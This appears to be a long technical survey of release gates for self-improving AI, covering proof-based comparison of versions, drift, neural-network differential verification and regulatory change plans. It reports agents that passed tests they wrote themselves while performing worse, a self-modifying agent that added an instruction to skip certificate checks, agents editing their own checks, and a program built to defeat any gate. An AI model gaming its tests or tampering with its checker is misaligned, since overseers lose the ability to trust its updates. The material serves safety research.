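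The post also describes two gaps in the guarantee. If the specification lets an email server list messages in any order, the server can choose an order that reveals something about another user's inbox. Even if the order is fixed, the server's response time can reveal the same thing. The post tentatively suggests that designers define a set of safe, fully determined behaviours and let the system choose one.

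Compilers suit this approach because everyone agrees on what a correct compiler should do. For other AI systems, each of the five premises can be disputed.

### More changes than people can review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. It also reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, processed about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by mid-2026.

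Developers elsewhere describe the same strain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from AI agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In another survey, reported in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 45 percent of 377 engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey.

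People still review code after companies adopt coding agents, but reviews take longer. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. After they introduced agents, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49 percent, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. The companies also involved 14 percent more employees in review. Agents wrote 23.3 percent of the review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing. A company that can tolerate the delay may not need a new way to vet changes.

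Another answer is to let AI do the reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that independent agents should check agents' code, and that people should step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. This would work on code that no prover can handle. But a reviewing agent's approval, like a language model's verdict that two programs are equivalent, is not a proof. The shortage of reviewers is a reason to automate the check, but not by itself a reason to compare the new version with the old one.

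### The old version as a specification

Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to explain why nobody can write a full specification. If the robot is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can comply by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. The requirement should have described a clean floor, but no proof could have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

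Comparing versions avoids the need for that definition. It relies instead on people's experience with the old version, much as engineers place "trust by experience" in a factory controller. But that experience covers a limited number of situations, and a proof of equivalence also carries over the old version's behaviour in every other situation, good or bad.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fault passed from version to version. The system, Hyperagents, contains one agent that does tasks and a second that rewrites the first one's instructions. Researchers gave it tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. In response, the second agent added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code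 for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

A comparison with the previous version could have caught the update that added the instruction to skip certificate checks, if the contract covered those checks. One version later, neither version checks certificates, so the comparison succeeds. An update that removes the instruction would change behaviour, so a gate that requires equivalence would reject it and leave the fault in place.

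Conditional equivalence solves that last problem by requiring agreement only where the old version behaved safely. But someone has to define "safely", for example as "never accepts an invalid certificate". That definition is a specification, though much shorter than a description of the whole system.

More generally, keeping a system the same conflicts with improving it. Full equivalence allows an update to make a system faster or cheaper to run, but most updates to AI systems are meant to change their answers. Relative correctness lets the new version give any answer that passes the old version's checks. But the more a contract allows to change, the less we can infer about the new version from the old one's record. Suppose the old version could never finish a task that takes a person more than an hour, and the new one can. The old version's record contains nothing about how the system behaves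 after finishing such a task.

### Small edits and small proofs

Even small edits need checking. Charalambous and colleagues cite a finding that 14.8 to 24.4 percent of fixes made to major operating systems after release were incorrect. Their method also shows why a proof about an edit can stay small, since one contract for a function applies everywhere the function is called.

However, a short edit can have large effects. The instruction to skip certificate checks may be a single sentence, but it affects every later program that opens a secure connection. A prover also can't analyze the instruction the way it analyzes code, because the effect depends on how a language model responds to English text. Training poses a further problem because a single update can change most of a model's parameters.

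The premise is more plausible for the ordinary code around a model, such as code that controls its permissions, keeps its logs or limits its spending. If an AI agent makes purchases through the payment program and rewrites that program, the prover only has to compare two short functions, however large the agent is. The proof can show that the agent still can't spend more than the balance, but not that its purchases will be sensible.

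Russell and colleagues hope that if designers build systems from distinct modules, guarantees about each module will combine into guarantees about the whole system. They add that researchers lack the formal tools to define and compare such designs.

A gate could also reject large edits and require a series of smaller ones, much as Davis built Milawa's final checker in stages. This makes each proof easier, but the guarantees must then hold across a longer series of updates.

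### Whether guarantees carry over

Partial equivalence, in the 2008 sense, doesn't carry over. Suppose someone asks three versions of the payment program for 40 from a balance of 100:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 40 |
| 2 | Runs forever, as it does on every request |
| 3 | Pays 400 |

Versions 1 and 2 are partially equivalent because they never both return a result for the same request. The same is true of versions 2 and 3. Both updates pass the gate, and the program now pays ten times the amount requested. The relation that Charalambous and colleagues prove has the same gap.

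Refinement does carry over. If R(V) is the set of input-output pairs that version V can produce, then:

```
if   R(V2) ⊆ R(V1)   and   R(V3) ⊆ R(V2),   then   R(V3) ⊆ R(V1)
```

Version 3 can give only results that version 2 could give, all of which version 1 could also give. If version 2 runs forever on every input, R(V2) is empty, and version 3 fails the gate if it ever pays anything. An update that hangs therefore makes the program useless but can't lead to a wrong payment. Requiring each version to stop wherever its predecessor did would also prevent the hang.

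A contract that tolerates small differences causes slower damage. Suppose each new version may pay up to 1 percent more than the one before. After 100 updates, a request for 100 could lead to a payment of:

```
100 × 1.01^100 = 270.48
```

Every update has met its contract, but payments have grown by a factor of 2.70.

One remedy is to compare each version with a fixed first version as well as with its immediate predecessor. Milawa does this by stating every fidelity claim relative to Level 1. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a similar approach that uses a set of original safety conditions as the fixed reference. These conditions must still hold, unmodified, as the system gains new abilities.

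Comparing every update with a fixed first version stops the drift but weakens the other premises. The program grows further from that version with each update, so the proofs stop being small. Intended changes also accumulate until the comparison fails, and someone then has to choose a new reference version. If the reference changes often, the drift returns.

Keeping a running total may take less work than comparing every new version with the first. If each proof shows that an update raises payments by at most a certain factor, multiplying those factors gives an upper limit on the increase since the first version. With a total allowance of 5 percent, the gate would accept four updates that might each add 1 percent and refuse the fifth, which could bring the increase to about 5.1 percent. Because the total counts the largest increase each proof allows, the gate may refuse an update when payments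 have hardly changed. A direct comparison with the first version could then show how much of the allowance remains. Neither the total nor the comparison is necessary for relations that carry over exactly from one update to the next, such as refinement.

### When the gate measures something else

Drift can also arise when a gate relies on a score. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of updates in which the score rises every time while the system gets worse. The gate tests each version on a set of tasks and stops the clock after a fixed time. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

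| Version | Tasks solved before time runs out | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the system solve one task quickly but give a wrong answer to another that it used to solve slowly. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit. An attempt to prove partial equivalence would fail at the first update, because version 1 gives a wrong answer where version 0 eventually gave the correct one. A tool that follows loops for only a few passes might miss the difference.

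Replaying old tests has a similar limitation. The guard in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) rejects changes that lower results on earlier cases by more than a set amount, but it can't detect losses that those cases don't test.

A gate based on statistics can also make mistakes. If it lets through 1 percent of harmful updates, about ten of every thousand will pass. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows that harmful changes keep accumulating unless the gate's error rates, added up over all updates, have a finite total. The gate must meet this condition without blocking nearly all good updates. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen gates built from trained classifiers on a self-improving neural controller,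 and none met both requirements. The study is a single-author preprint about one small controller, so it is weak evidence about other systems.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the total risk by giving the gate an error budget. For example, a gate with a budget of 5 percent could accept a 2.5 percent risk of error on the first proposal and halve the risk it accepts on each later one. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement stays within 5 percent. But by the tenth proposal the permitted risk is only about 0.005 percent, so the gate needs far more evidence and will miss more real improvements. A sound proof uses none of this budget, although the contract can still be wrong.

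### Keeping the checker out of reach

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents, unlike compilers, may modify their own tests. An agent that can edit the contract or the prover can pass any check. Pu and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that people have to reassess the safeguards whenever a system revises its own method of improvement.

The obvious precaution is to deny the system permission to change the checker, the contracts and the program that installs updates. The restriction also has to cover the software underneath the checker, such as its compiler. The LessWrong post cites an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker changes a compiler so that it secretly adds a back door to a certain program and adds the same trick to any new version of the compiler. The attacker then removes the change from the compiler's source code.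 After that, comparing source code reveals nothing wrong, but the compiled program still contains the back door.

A proposed version can also exploit a gate that it can't edit. Moser and colleagues describe a program q that runs a copy of the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

```
q:  if the gate accepts q:   behave badly
    otherwise:               behave well
```

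The program q is a bad update if the gate accepts it and a good one if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but such a program still exists. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help either. A gate that accepts only sound proofs will reject q, which loses one good update but does no harm.

A checker may also need improvements, for example when the system moves to another programming language. People can make these changes from outside, or the system can propose them and prove that they are acceptable. The second option raises a problem in logic.

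### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design in which the system itself supplies the proof. As Moser and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, a numerical score for how well the machine can expect to achieve its goals.

Proving that the new version will do better than the old one differs from proving the two equivalent, because somebody has to define "better" for every situation the machine might face. That brings back the full specification that comparing versions was meant to avoid.

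The machine will also miss improvements. Moser and colleagues show this with a score that is 1 if a program returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that a new program is an improvement, the machine must establish that the old one never returns 1 on input 0. If the old program runs forever, running it can't establish this. A proof sometimes can, but any fixed proof system will fail to confirm infinitely many real improvements.

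### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI system will hand over to a successor only after proving that the successor's conclusions are true, and that both use the same formal system, T, for their proofs. For every statement A that the successor might act on, the old version then has to prove in T:

```
if T proves A, then A is true
```

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that T can prove this only for statements A that T can already prove. Let A be "0 = 1". If T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then T also proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the general claim, and the old version can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The old version might be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

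Russell and colleagues describe the same difficulty and say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can overcome it. It can arise in a Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find later.

Many relational claims avoid the obstacle because they don't say that anyone's conclusions are true:

| Claim to prove | Does it meet the obstacle? |
|---|---|
| The new version gives the same output as the old one on every input | No |
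| The new version takes only actions that the old one could have taken | No |
| Every statement the new checker accepts has a proof that the old checker would accept | No |
| Every statement the new version proves is true | Yes, if it uses the same formal system or a stronger one |

The third claim has the same form as Milawa's fidelity claim. Under each of the first three claims, the new version is only as trustworthy as the old one, which people have to judge on other grounds. These claims also allow the new version to find proofs faster, but not to rely on a principle of reasoning that the old version lacked.

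### Does undecidability rule the method out?

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result about halting. If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Moser and colleagues say that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit construction of q and a proof that searching for an improvement can be as impossible as judging one. Both guarantees hold again if the gate limits the number of proposals and scores each one only on what it does within a fixed time. Running the gate takes longer than this fixed time, so q can't finish within it.

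*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, makes a stronger claim. It treats self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its successor. For certain rules, it proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof correctly applies a known result, Rice's theorem, "one level up", as the preprint puts it.

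The preprint concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow, and one of the preprint's own examples contradicts it. In that example, a program is "safe" if it returns an answer on every input. The update keeps the answer for input 0 and makes the program run forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current program is safe, which the conclusion assumes we know.

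The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Let n be the number that the old program returned on input 0. Suppose the updated program first runs program n on input n, and answers as before only once that run finishes. Predicting whether the update is safe would then require solving the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. The payment program is a counterexample if every update raises the limit by 1 and leaves the balance check alone. Each version then behaves differently from the last, but a short proof by induction shows that no version pays more than the balance. The theorem doesn't apply to this update rule, because the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem but makes the system less able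 to improve.

Another theorem in the preprint shows that, for any verifier that examines a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, there is a series of programs that behave well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a fair objection to testing, but a proof works from the program's code and can cover every input, as the proof for the loop pair does.

These theorems rule out a gate that works for all programs, accepts every good update and never accepts a bad one, but a particular edit may still be checkable. A sound gate can still accept many good updates, though how many depends on the programs and the prover.

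## Comparing two versions of a neural network

Most of an AI system's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, so a gate that checks only the surrounding code misses most of what an update can change. Researchers have built tools that prove relations between two sets of these numbers. The proofs cover every input in a stated region, but the networks compared are thousands of times smaller than today's language models.

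A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function. In most of the networks below, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, v), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant 0 that receives 3 and 4 computes 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes −2 and outputs 0. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. An image classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

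Engineers can change the weights by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, by pruning, which removes weights or whole units, or by fine-tuning, which trains the network further on new data. Such a network has no loop that could run forever, so partial equivalence doesn't run into the problems that hanging programs cause.

### What the two networks should share

Full equality is rarely a realistic goal, because almost any change to the weights changes the scores slightly. Researchers prove one of these relations instead:

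| Relation | Requirement for every input in a region X |
|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | No score changes by ε or more |
| Top-1 equivalence | Both networks rank the same class first |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | Both rank the same class first if the old network's confidence is at least δ |

The region X might be all the images made by taking one photograph and making each pixel up to 3 shades lighter or darker. The proof does not cover inputs outside X.

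ε-equivalence doesn't guarantee the same class. If the old scores for "cat" and "dog" are 5.1 and 5.0, and the new ones are 5.0 and 5.1, each score has changed by only 0.1 but the answer is different. Nor does Top-1 equivalence limit how much the scores change, since doubling all of them leaves the ranking as it was.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proposed the third relation in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. It is a form of conditional equivalence whose condition is the old network's confidence. The softmax function turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two classes and scores of 3 and 1, the confidence in the first is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Teuber and colleagues show that if the confidence is at least δ, the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1−δ)). For a confidence of 0.9, the lead is at least 2.19.

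*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if no score changes by more than τ, the lead changes by at most 2τ, which connects the first relation to the third. So if no score changes by more than 1.09, the class can't change on any input where the old network is at least 90 percent confident.

The third relation depends on the old network's confidence being meaningful, and a network can be confidently wrong. The relation also doesn't carry over from one update to the next. Suppose δ is 0.9 and version 1 is 95 percent confident that an image shows a cat. Version 2 must also answer "cat", but may be only 60 percent confident. Because that is below δ, the next proof doesn't cover this image, and version 3 can answer "dog". Top-1 equivalence does carry over if there are no ties. With ε-equivalence, the permitted changes add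 up over successive updates.

### How hard it is to decide

Equivalence of ReLU networks is decidable, unlike equivalence of programs in general. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, returning 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. A network with 300 units has at most 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, so an algorithm could in principle compare the formulas for all of them. In practice, 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is far too many patterns to check one by one.

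*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) establishes how hard it is to check whether two ReLU networks compute the same function on all inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the networks' size. For any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, the problem is coNP-complete. If someone supplies an input on which the networks differ, it is easy to check, but there is no known algorithm that can always establish in polynomial time that no such input exists, and most computer scientists believe such an algorithm is impossible.

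Allowing small differences doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence is also coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues prove the same for Top-1 equivalence and show that δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard.

Some special cases are easier. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a polynomial-time test for three-layer networks with a narrow enough layer and no unusual coincidences among their weights. Without either restriction, the problem is coNP-hard. These results concern the worst case. Two versions of a network usually have similar weights, and a tool can exploit that similarity.

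### Passing the difference through the layers

The obvious way to compare two networks is to calculate the range of each one's output and subtract. The following example, based on one from Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, shows why this works badly. Each network has one unit, and rounding the weight 2.1 to a whole number gives the new version:

```
Old(x) = max(0, 2.1·x)        New(x) = max(0, 2·x)        x from −1 to 1
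```

The old output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the new one between 0 and 2. If we know only these ranges, New − Old could be anything from −2.1 to 2. This calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same x, so it includes impossible cases, such as the old network receiving 1 while the new one receives −1.

Differential verification instead starts with the difference between the two versions. Before the ReLU, this difference is 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so the difference stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

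The next layer multiplies these outputs by another weight. The difference after that step has two parts:

```
new difference = new weight × difference so far
                 + change in the weight × old value
```

Suppose the next weight is 1.9 in the old network and 2 in the new one. The first part is 2 times a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second is 0.1 times a number between 0 and 2.1. Here are the results of both methods:

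| Stage | Separate ranges, then subtract | Difference passed through | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the unit | −2.1 to 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |
| After the next weight | −3.99 to 4 | −0.2 to 0.41 | 0 to 0.01 |

The second method is far tighter but still imprecise, because it doesn't account for the two rounding errors nearly cancelling. To prove that the difference is below 0.05, we can split the region at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0, both units are off and the difference is exactly 0. For x from 0 to 1, both are on, and keeping x as a symbol gives a final difference of exactly 0.01x. The difference is therefore below 0.05 across the whole region.

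The method pairs the layers of the two networks much as a product program pairs the passes of two loops, and the limits on the difference act as the coupling invariant. Paulsen and colleagues also tried merging both networks into one and giving it to an ordinary network verifier. When they tested this on a network and an exact copy of it, the verifier ReluVal hadn't finished after several hours and another, DeepPoly, could not find a proof however long it ran, while ReluDiff needed less than a second.

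### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. Most came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and have 300 hidden units each. The largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, has four hidden layers of 1,024 units.

ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 ε-equivalence properties within 30 minutes each, and neither of the other two tools proved more than 413. These properties concern only the score for the intended class. On the largest network, when every pixel could vary by 3 shades out of 255, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases.

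ReluDiff loses precision when a unit may be either on or off, because it then often replaces a formula in x with a fixed range. The range no longer shows how the difference depends on the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a successor from the same year, keeps formulas as upper and lower limits. It also gives some differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. In a small example with four hidden units, separate ranges for the two networks limit the difference to between −21.83 and 21.12, ReluDiff to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and 1.18.

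The gain was large on the network with 4,096 hidden units. In this test, a few randomly chosen pixels of a 784-pixel image could take any shade:

| Pixels that can vary | Proved by ReluDiff (improved version), out of 100 | Proved by NeuroDiff, out of 100 | NeuroDiff's total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 18 | 88 | 100 | 9 |
| 21 | 30 | 100 | 17 |
| 24 | 1 | 99 | 131 |
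| 27 | 0 | 83 | 830 |

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, describes the possible values with zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of terms that range from −1 to 1. Both networks share the terms that come from the input. In the one-unit example, if e stands for x, the old unit receives 2.1e, the new one receives 2e, and the difference is −0.1e. When a ReLU prevents an exact formula, VeryDiff adds a new term large enough to cover the error.

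The experiments compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. To use α,β-CROWN, the two versions had to be merged into one network. All the new versions were made by pruning, and some were then trained further.

| Task of the networks | Relation | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | Scores within 0.05 | 306 | 121 | 150 |
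| Handwritten digits | Scores within 1 | 701 | 175 | 352 |
| Particle physics | Same class where confident | 1,600 | 18 | 77 |

The time limit was two minutes per case for the first two rows and ten minutes for the third. VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster on the aircraft cases that both tools settled, and more than 300 times faster on the particle physics cases. α,β-CROWN found more differences in the digit networks, with 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62.

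Many of the cases went unproved because the networks really did differ, not because the tool failed. VeryDiff found counterexamples in 153 of the 306 aircraft cases and in 1,427 of the 1,600 physics cases. Some of the pruned physics networks were poor replacements, since their accuracy had fallen from about 75 percent to below 40 percent.

The physics networks were also tiny, with 40 to 160 hidden units. They had to be, because the researchers wanted guarantees over large parts of the input space rather than small regions around individual examples. Even so, some proofs covered very little of that space. For three networks, both tools could guarantee that the new version would give the same class as the old one only where the old one was at least 99.99999 percent confident.

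Passing the difference through the layers doesn't help with every relation. For ordinary Top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases with this method than without it (885 against 895 on one set of digit tests). The old network may put a class first by a tiny margin, so even a small difference can change the answer. Requiring the old network to have a confidence of at least 0.9 guarantees a lead of about 2.2 in the raw scores, which small differences can't overturn.

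These changes made proofs faster, but the networks tested have not grown much. The largest network in Teuber and colleagues' tests has 3,072 hidden units, fewer than the largest tested in 2020.

### Quantized, pruned and retrained versions

The type of update affects how hard it is to compare two versions. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a tool for proving limits on the error that quantization causes. In one set of experiments on five networks, the tool proved more limits on four of them as the precision rose from 4 to 10 bits, going from 68 to 107 on the first network. On the fifth, which took the longest to analyse, it proved none at any precision.

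Another approach reuses the old network's proof, as He and colleagues do for programs. When a verifier proves a property, it rules out many combinations of units being on or off. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes how to save the reasons for ruling them out and try them on a compressed version of the network. The reasons carry over well after quantization, which mostly leaves the same units on, but less well after pruning, so the search takes longer for pruned networks. The paper concedes that the method's overall performance "may not be satisfactory", largely because of the solver it uses.

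Retraining can change every weight a little. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21 or 51 percent of the weights in three digit-recognition networks, then retrained them, which brought accuracy back to within about 0.1 percentage points of the original. VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 cases when it tracked the difference between the two versions directly, and 106 when it didn't. The advantage shrank as the weights moved further apart, and in tests on smaller networks it was also lower with four hidden layers than with two. The method is therefore poorly suited to a deep network after a long fine-tuning run.

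Researchers have since extended VeryDiff to other comparisons. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses it to bound the difference between a network and a version whose activation functions are replaced with polynomials so that the network can run on encrypted data. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses VeryDiff's zonotopes to analyze how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input.

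Another problem is that computers round numbers as they run a network, as they do with the loop pair when c is 0.1. Teuber and colleagues note that no available tool for comparing networks, including theirs, comes with a principled argument that its proofs remain valid under this rounding. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs the network, especially when a difference is close to the limit.

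### The distance to language models

The digit network with four layers of 1,024 units has about 4 million weights. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the smaller models Charalambous and colleagues used to write contracts, has about 27 billion, nearly 7,000 times as many. Its calculations are also harder to bound than a ReLU network's, because language models multiply computed values by one another as well as by fixed weights.

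Even a much faster tool would need a suitable region of inputs. Changing every pixel in an image by up to 3 shades usually leaves the same picture, so it makes sense to require the same answer throughout that region. A language model instead takes tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. Changing one token can turn "approve the payment" into "refuse the payment", and no obvious region contains all the ways of making the same request.

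A limit on the scores also covers only one step. The model chooses a token, adds it to the text and reads the result before choosing the next. If the old and new versions ever choose different tokens, their inputs differ from then on, and a proof that assumes equal inputs no longer applies.

Proofs can still help with large models when the weights stay the same. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether implementations in different software frameworks compute the same function, and describes related tools for models that run across many processors. Several of these tools use e-graphs, the data structure that KestRel uses to compare programs. Such a proof could show that moving a model to new software hasn't changed the function it computes, but it doesn't show what happens when training changes the weights.

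A simpler check can establish where a quantized model came from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that an independent party repeat the quantization and compare hashes, short fingerprints of the resulting files. If quantization always produces the same file from the same inputs, any secret edit made during the process will cause a mismatch. On the platforms tested, one compiler setting was enough to make the process repeatable, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Matching hashes show which model the file was quantized from, but not whether it behaves like that model.

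### Counting what got worse

For large models, developers rely on tests. Accuracy alone can hide regressions, as in this example, where both versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent, but the new version fails on 30 questions that the old one answered correctly. Machine-learning researchers call these failures negative flips. When the check is whether the answer is right, they are the same as differential errors, which a new version cannot have under relative correctness.

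Negative flips matter most to people who have learned where they can rely on the old version. A doctor who no longer double-checks a program on simple fractures is worse off if the new version starts missing them, even if it is better at difficult ones.

Language models often choose among likely tokens at random, so even identical versions can give different answers. If two such versions each answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, asking each once gives a 9 percent chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old one is right and the new one wrong. Developers therefore need to ask several times, or compare the old version with itself to see how often this happens by chance.

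If developers draw n requests at random from those that users send, and find no negative flips, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of negative flips is below about 3/n. With 3,000 requests, the limit is 0.1 percent, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 negative flips daily. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a negative flip.

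*SimCert* (2026) develops a probabilistic certificate of this general kind for quantized and pruned networks. Unlike a proof, this guarantee depends on how likely each input is. If users start sending different requests, or an attacker searches for the rare requests that fail, the calculated rate no longer applies.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices already have to decide which updates to AI systems need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves with each round of training. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described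 in the plan without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided that, on a fixed set of test scans, the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one and raises no more false alarms. The plan couldn't allow the manufacturer to turn the program into a tumour detector, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

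Such a plan resembles a change contract. The manufacturer writes it before the new version exists, and an outside body approves it. The evidence is usually weaker than a proof, because the new version only has to pass tests on a sample of patients. But the approach works for networks of any size, and it sets the standard before anyone knows how the new version will perform.

The law also limits one kind of drift. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes, much as Milawa compares every new checker with Level 1.

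## How self-modifying agents are checked in practice

An AI agent is a language model combined with the code, instructions and stored notes that let it carry out tasks. Many self-modifying agents leave the model's weights alone and edit the rest, so their updates are short pieces of code or text rather than changes to billions of numbers. Even so, the checks researchers have built to decide whether to accept an update rarely require a proof relating the new version to the old one. The evidence they require ranges from tests the agent wrote itself to formal proofs about part of the program around the model.

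### Tests written by the agent

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them without getting better at its task. Guo, Cao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using seven language models and five Atari games. In each run, a model started with a weak game-playing program and tests for that program, and it could edit both over ten rounds. The researchers separately measured how well the program played on a hidden version of the game that behaved slightly differently.

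All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest passed all its tests and scored no points in the game. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on the game Breakout, the program's real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on the agent's tests stayed near 100 percent.

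Stricter rules for the tests didn't reliably help. The researchers tried forbidding the agent to weaken its tests and, separately, requiring each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule led to a lower final score than no rule for four of the six models.

A hidden comparison with the current program worked better. The gate accepts a new program only if its average score in games the agent can't see is at least the current program's average minus a small allowance. The agent learns only whether its program was accepted. With this gate, all six models ended with better Breakout programs, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. These results are averages of three runs, which sometimes differed widely.

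Much of the benefit may come from being able to restore the old program. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. It was 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests but restored the old program after a rejection.

The allowance also permits drift, like the payment contract that let each version pay 1 percent more than the last.

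### Benchmark scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses public benchmarks instead of the agent's own tests. It takes its name from the Gödel machine but does not require a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change to an AI system will be beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another.

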